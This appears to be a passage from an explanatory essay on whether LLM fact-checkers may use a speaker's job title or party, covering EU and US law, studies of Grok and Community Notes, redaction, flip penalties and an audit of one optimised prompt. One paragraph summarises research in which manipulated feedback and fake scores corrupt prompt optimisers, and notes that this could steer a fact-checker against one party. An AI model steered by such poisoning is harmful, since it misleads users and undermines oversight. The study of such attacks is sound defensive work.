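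The Act's transparency duties have applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. A chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest must be labelled, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties don't limit which facts about a speaker the chatbot may use. The Act would not cover a purely academic experiment, because it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Data-protection law still applies alongside the Act.

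The protection of political opinions also affects audits, because an auditor can't compare error rates by party without knowing each speaker's party. Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Steptoe, another law firm, providers and users of other systems have a similar but narrower permission that applies only when the processing is strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone auditing a fact-checker for party bias would have to argue that uneven verdicts pose such a risk.

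In the US, federal anti-discrimination laws cover particular areas, such as employment, housing and credit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't list political party or job title, though some states and Washington, D.C. protect political affiliation or activity at work. An employer's screening tool could still violate Title VII if it marked down applicants for having job titles held mostly by women. A verdict on a senator's claim falls outside employment, housing and credit.

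Neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal anti-discrimination law specifically addresses whether a fact-checking prompt may use a speaker's job title or political party, and the choice of attributes is mostly up to the developer. Other rules apply to how the verdict is used. For example, if a platform removes or demotes a post because of the verdict, the EU's Digital Services Act generally requires the platform to give the poster a reason.

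### Fact-checkers that can see the author

Millions of people already see the results of such choices on X, where users can tag Grok under a post. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 requests from March to May 2025. About 80% were replies to an existing post, and in 17.8% the user asked Grok to verify something. Grok therefore often judges another person's words in a thread that also shows who wrote them.

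Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. This could mean that those posts were false more often, that users chose which posts to check differently, or that the bots rated them lower because of the account.

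Observational data can't separate these explanations. Renault and colleagues found that both Democratic and Republican users were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, so the posts are not a random sample. But this doesn't show whether users chose more doubtful posts from one side. Testing whether the bots react to the account would require counterfactual swaps.

Comparing the bots with human fact-checkers would help to measure error rates by party, but it requires more data than Renault and colleagues had. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with Grok 54.5% of the time, with Perplexity 57.7%, and with one another 64.0%. If the sample had 25 true posts from each party and a false-positive rate of around 30%, the difference between the parties' rates would have a standard error of 13 points, so only a gap of about 25 points or more would be distinguishable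 from chance.

Grok's instructions about whom to trust also changed during those months, so any average over the full period mixes verdicts given under different instructions. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Grok's developer, xAI, had added an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Two months earlier, an update had added an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The July instruction resembles BO-LLM's clause about the "bias of the source", except that a company wrote it for a live product. It applies to a whole group of sources, whatever their individual records.

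X also has Community Notes, short corrections that users propose and rate. AI programs can now propose them too, and the news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. One clause in one program's prompt can therefore affect a large share of X's corrections.

The largest of these programs, X's own Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that raters found helpful in June 2026 (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). It uses a separate model to pick posts likely to receive a helpful note. That model's inputs include the author's follower count, verification status, posting history and past notes, and whether the account is a known parody, but not job title or party. This is close to the compromise of using only individual records, and human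 raters still decide which notes appear.

Even so, party can affect the choice of posts indirectly. The model learns from which posts received helpful notes in the past, whoever wrote them. *Request a Note* (2025) found that posts from right-leaning accounts were more likely to receive notes. Right-leaning falsehoods may simply be more common online, as Indicator points out in a summary of related research. But if note writers also select posts unevenly, the model can learn that pattern from authors' past notes and the text of their posts, even without a party label.

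Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, give the post's author a more explicit role. Their program, which published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, first prompts a model to identify the author, look for signs of parody and summarise how commenters understood the post. Another model then uses this summary to decide whether the post needs a note. Li and Bakker wanted to avoid treating satire or opinion as a false claim, so they meant the author's identity to clarify what the post was saying.

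It did so only partly. Raters said that a note wasn't needed in 36.6% of critical ratings of the program's notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The prompts also don't stop the second model from treating the author's identity as evidence about the claim. One of the sample summaries mentions that the author is a senator and that many commenters call the claim unverified, which could easily make a model more likely to judge the claim false. Li and Bakker published their prompts in full, so an auditor could test this by changing only the author in the summary.

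## Restricting the search and recording the audit

A developer who decides that a fact-checker shouldn't use job title or party still has to enforce that decision during the prompt search. The developer can remove the attributes from the data, ban prompts that mention them, tell the model to ignore them, or lower the score of prompts whose verdicts change when those attributes are swapped. Removal is the strongest option because the other three leave the information in the classifier's input.

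### Removing the attributes

A few lines of code can delete job title, state and party from LIAR's records. The developer has to delete them both during the search and in real use. A prompt found on redacted records may never mention party, but the classifier will still process that field if the live records include it. Hiding the fields only from the model that writes the critiques also leaves them in the classifier's input, even though it makes the prompts look cleaner.

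Clues to the speaker remain in the statement and the context. "When I was governor" reveals the job, and "Liberty University" helps to identify the Texas senator. Style can also be a clue. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a language model could infer people's demographic attributes from how they wrote, without explicit disclosures or names. A one-sentence claim contains much less style than a chat log, but its topic may reveal the speaker's party. The developer can measure what is left by asking the classifier to guess the party from the redacted record. Accurate guesses show that the redaction is incomplete, but not that the verdicts depend on party.

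Redaction also removes information needed to judge some statements, like the one about bank bailouts. The developer could let the classifier abstain on those statements, or restore the speaker's name only for them.

After redaction, a critic can still introduce an instruction to consider "credibility", which the classifier would then have to judge from the statement and its context alone.

### Bans and instructions to ignore

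A filter can reject any candidate prompt that contains "job title", "party" or "state". It has to match whole words, or "state" would rule out every prompt containing "Statement". BO-LLM's round 5 prompt passes this filter because it uses the phrase "the credibility and bias of the source". The starting prompt also passes because it refers only to vague "other information". Adding "source" to the list would reject the round 5 prompt, but it would also block a useful instruction to check a statistic against its source.

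A language model could check the meaning of each prompt instead of its words, but the search would tend to keep any clauses about the speaker that the model missed if they raised the score. If the model misses 5% of such clauses and the search produces 100 of them, about five will get through.

Telling the model to ignore an attribute can backfire. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also ran each decision with race and gender removed to get the model's blind answer. The table shows the average distance from that answer in log-odds. A distance of 1.34 means the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 4, and 3.85 means a factor of about 47.

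| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions reduced some differences between groups, and no significant differences remained with the redacted version in the last row. But they often changed how readily the models said "yes" regardless of group. An instruction to ignore party could similarly bring the verdicts on Republicans and Democrats closer together while shifting both, and a swap test would not detect the shift. The developer should therefore compare the verdicts with those on redacted records as well, including for C-MOP's best prompt, which tells the model to ignore the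 speaker's identity.

*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) reports better results for fairness instructions, which it tested on data about individuals. Prompts such as "Ignore sex completely when making predictions" made the results significantly fairer, often with little loss of accuracy. But the paper measured fairness by demographic parity, which requires only that men and women receive the favourable label equally often. Individual answers can still depend heavily on sex when these rates match, so the two results are compatible.

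Christian and Mazor succeeded by sending a redacted request to a fresh copy of the model, which can't react to details it never receives. The models were unreliable at doing this themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a fresh copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns. Because LIAR's fields are separate, ordinary code can do the redaction better.

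### Subtracting a penalty for flips

If the attributes have to stay in the input, the search can score each prompt $p$ by its accuracy $A$ minus a multiple of its flip rate $F$:

$$J_\lambda(p)=A(p)-\lambda F(p)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for fewer flips. In this invented example, one prompt includes a question about the source's credibility, another has the model compare figures with official statistics, and a third makes it answer "not a lie" every time.

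| Prompt | Accuracy | Flip rate | Score, λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 66% | 16% | 66.0 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| Statistics | 63% | 6% | 63.0 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Always "not a lie" | 56% | 0% | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

The credibility prompt is the most accurate. It beats the statistics prompt by 3 points but has 10 points more flips, so the two tie at $\lambda=3/10$, and the statistics prompt scores higher above that. When $\lambda$ is above about 1.17, the third prompt scores highest even though it is useless, because it always gives the same answer and so never flips. A developer can avoid choosing $\lambda$ by setting a limit on flips and taking the most accurate prompt below it. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* did something similar in an automatic prompt search, selecting the most accurate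 instructions among those with a demographic parity of at least 0.9.

The penalty also adds noise. On 50 statements, a flip rate of 10% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the search will favour prompts whose measured flip rate is low by luck. Random word choice causes flips too, so penalising the average change in the model's probability of "false" is better where that probability is available. Each swap also requires another run of the classifier. In BO-LLM, the developer could add swapped copies to the 75 control statements. The Gaussian process could then distinguish two prompts that differ only in how party affects the classifier's output.

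A low flip rate for party can hide dependence on a related attribute. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) makes this point about lending, where changing only a person's race or gender leaves postcode and type of work in place as proxies. A prompt that biases the classifier against Texans instead of Republicans would produce no flips when only party is swapped. The developer should therefore also swap job, state and party together, using combinations that occur in the data.

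A penalty can reward refusals. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained to avoid protected attributes sometimes discard both the attribute and what the person reported, or refuse to answer. Audits that look only at answered cases miss these refusals, so the flip rate should count a change from a verdict to a refusal as a flip.

But some flips are legitimate, so the penalty shouldn't cover every statement. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in training in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the answers should match, should differ or could do either. They applied their corrections only to pairs whose answers should match. A prompt search could likewise penalise flips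 on the claim about business closures but not on the one about bank bailouts.

Demir and colleagues' results also suggest that a penalty may only partly solve the problem. Training for helpfulness alone increased the differences between groups, and all four of the corrections they tried slowed this growth without preventing it. One correction did well on benchmarks with fixed answers, but in longer answers the model inserted remarks about the person's group. If a fact-checker publishes explanations, the developer should therefore check whether swaps change the explanations as well as the verdicts.

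*When Gradients Collide* (2026), a paper on how prompt searches with several goals fail, warns that optimised judging prompts inherit biases from the model and from human labels. It recommends auditing these prompts before sensitive uses. Prompts from a penalised search need such an audit too.

### UNMASK: finding patterns and editing them out

All these measures assume that the developer knows which attributes to look for. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for spurious patterns in text classifiers:

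1. A language model reads batches of texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a test in code, for example whether a sentence contains "never", "no" or "not".
2. The program runs the tests on 5,000 texts. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It then looks at texts where a pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often.
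4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava first applied this to pairs of sentences, where the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The program narrowed 625 proposed patterns to ten. BERT, an older small language model, relied on nine, and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern most strongly linked to a label, which raised the odds of that label tenfold. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label. But the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large.

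Ravuru and Srivastava tested trained classifiers, not prompts, and did not test any source attributes. Their most relevant test was on toxic comments, where six of the ten patterns contained words for groups, such as "muslim" or "black", but these words describe people mentioned in a comment, not its author. The ten also included insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing those had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 66 points. Since an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, this result shows that UNMASK can identify a pattern the classifier uses, but not establish that the pattern is spurious. For job title, it is harder to establish that the pattern is spurious than that it is used.

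UNMASK would be more useful on redacted records than on the original LIAR records, where job title and party already have their own fields. In redacted records, it could find remaining clues such as "when I was governor" and test whether verdicts depend on them. It would miss a statement that only sounds as if it comes from one party, because its patterns have to be simple enough to write as code.

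### Causal prompt optimisation

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the search itself by separating a prompt's effect from the difficulty of the questions. They first collected scores for many combinations of prompt and question, such as 201 prompts on 185 mathematics problems. A program turned each prompt and question into a short list of numbers representing its meaning, $\mathbf{z}$ for the prompt and $\mathbf{x}$ for the question. One model then predicted the score $Y$ from the question alone, $m(\mathbf{x})$, and another predicted the prompt's numbers from the question, $e(\mathbf{x})$. After subtracting both predictions, the program fitted

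$$Y-m(\mathbf{x})=\theta(\mathbf{x})^{\top}\bigl(\mathbf{z}-e(\mathbf{x})\bigr)+\varepsilon$$

The left side is how much better the answer was than expected for a question of that difficulty. $\theta(\mathbf{x})$ estimates how much each aspect of the prompt contributes on similar questions, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. For each new question, a language model writes 35 candidate prompts over three rounds. The program picks the one with the highest predicted gain over a baseline prompt, without running any candidate on the question.

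The predictions were weak. Chen and colleagues compared the predicted ranking with the real one using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.06 and 0.15 on their three tasks, compared with 0.04 to 0.13 for an ordinary prediction model. The method had the highest accuracy on every task, but by small margins:

| Task | Test questions | Causal prompt optimisation | Best rival |
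|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 300 | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Drawing charts | 400 | 54.8% | 53.3% |
| Data analysis | 90 | 65.3% | 62.3% |

The lead in mathematics is only two problems, and it is unclear how much the correction for difficulty contributed. The counts in Chen and colleagues' data show that every prompt ran on every question, so no prompt could score higher by getting easier ones. BO-LLM also tests all its candidates on the same batches, so it has little need for this correction.

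None of the three tasks involved source attributes, and the method might not reject a spurious attribute. A clause about job title that works only because of how PolitiFact picks statements would still raise accuracy on LIAR, so the clause would be kept even if its effect were estimated perfectly. The method also estimates the effect of a whole prompt, compressed into 10 to 30 numbers, so it can't isolate the effect of a single clause.

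### Features that an auditor can inspect

Another kind of search keeps each feature of a text separate. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Dataset-Level Feature Discovery*, Cosma, Szehr and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose five to ten features, each with a name, a definition and a question to extract its value. The model answers these questions for every text, and a simple linear classifier predicts the label from the answers alone. The program calculates how much each feature contributes to the predictions, and a language model uses these results to improve the instructions for proposing features.

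On a dataset of toxic requests to chatbots, the features included "roleplay_instruction" and "profanity_frequency". F1 rose from 0.85 with the original instructions to 0.91. The search compared features on a fixed set of 512 texts, and Cosma and colleagues describe no separate test set, so the winner's curse may have inflated the gain.

BO-LLM's prompt has no separate value for "source credibility" that an auditor could inspect. If credibility were instead a column with a value for every statement, an auditor could check whether the values were lower for one party, delete the column, retrain the classifier and measure the loss.

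Some proposed features restated the label, such as "sentiment_label" in a task about sentiment, so the program gives these a low score. "Source credibility" could also restate the label if the model infers it from the claim. The model that fills in the columns also reads the whole text, so if the text included the speaker's party, party could affect even a column such as the certainty of the wording. Cosma and colleagues didn't test this because they used financial news and chatbot requests, which had no speaker fields.

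### Who supplies the labels and scores

These searches are no more trustworthy than the feedback they use. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that manipulated feedback corrupts prompt optimisers much more than manipulated queries alone do. One attack used fake scores and required no access to the system that produces the real ones. A simple defence reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the attacks made systems more likely to comply with harmful requests, not whether they biased a fact-checker.

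Someone who can change a fact-checker's labels or scores could steer the search towards distrusting one party without editing the prompt. Melcer and colleagues' searches coped well with wrong answers, but nobody had chosen those errors to push the prompt in a political direction. The developer should record who supplied each label and score, and prevent those people from changing the test set. Ratings from the public need particular care because a group of users can coordinate them. Counterfactual swaps are a useful safeguard because they require no labels.

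### The audit record for BO-LLM

This record covers the round 5 prompt, the last one that Ballew and colleagues print. Their search ran for ten rounds and accuracy peaked in round 7, so the prompt selected at the end may be different. The audited clause is an instruction to the model to consider "the credibility and bias of the source".

Before running any test, the auditor should write down how large an effect must be to count. The auditor then works down the table and stops at the first row that settles what to do with the clause. Rejecting the clause means deleting it.

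| Test | Known from the paper | Missing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feedback sound? | The labels come from LIAR, and the program checks for reversed answers | A log of all candidates, and whether the test set influenced the choice of prompt | Rerun the search if the test set influenced the choice |
| Is the gain real? | Accuracy rose from 0.470 to 0.570, but identical prompts varied by 5–10% | Test-set size, model name and verdicts on individual statements | Reject the whole prompt if it doesn't beat the starting prompt on about 630 fresh statements |
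| Did the clause cause the gain? | The prompt also adds factual accuracy and replaces "lie" with "false" | Runs without the clause and with control clauses | Reject the clause if deleting it costs no accuracy or control clauses help as much |
| Do verdicts depend on the speaker? | The input includes job title, state and party, but no past ratings | Swaps, placebos, reruns and shuffled attributes | If the clause doesn't increase dependence on the speaker, rewrite it without mentioning the source |
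| Are the attributes evidence? | The researchers reduced six ratings to two labels | The cutoff between the labels, and a baseline that uses only the attributes | Reject the clause if the attributes add nothing to the model's judgement of the content |
| Does the gain hold elsewhere? | The researchers report this prompt's accuracy only on LIAR | Accuracy by group, and a random sample of political statements | Reject the clause if its gain disappears on the random sample |
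| May the classifier use the attributes? | The paper describes an experiment, not a fact-checking service | The intended use, the cost of false accusations and the option to give no verdict | Keep the clause for choosing which claims people should check. For published verdicts, rewrite it so that the speaker's identity only clarifies what the statement means |
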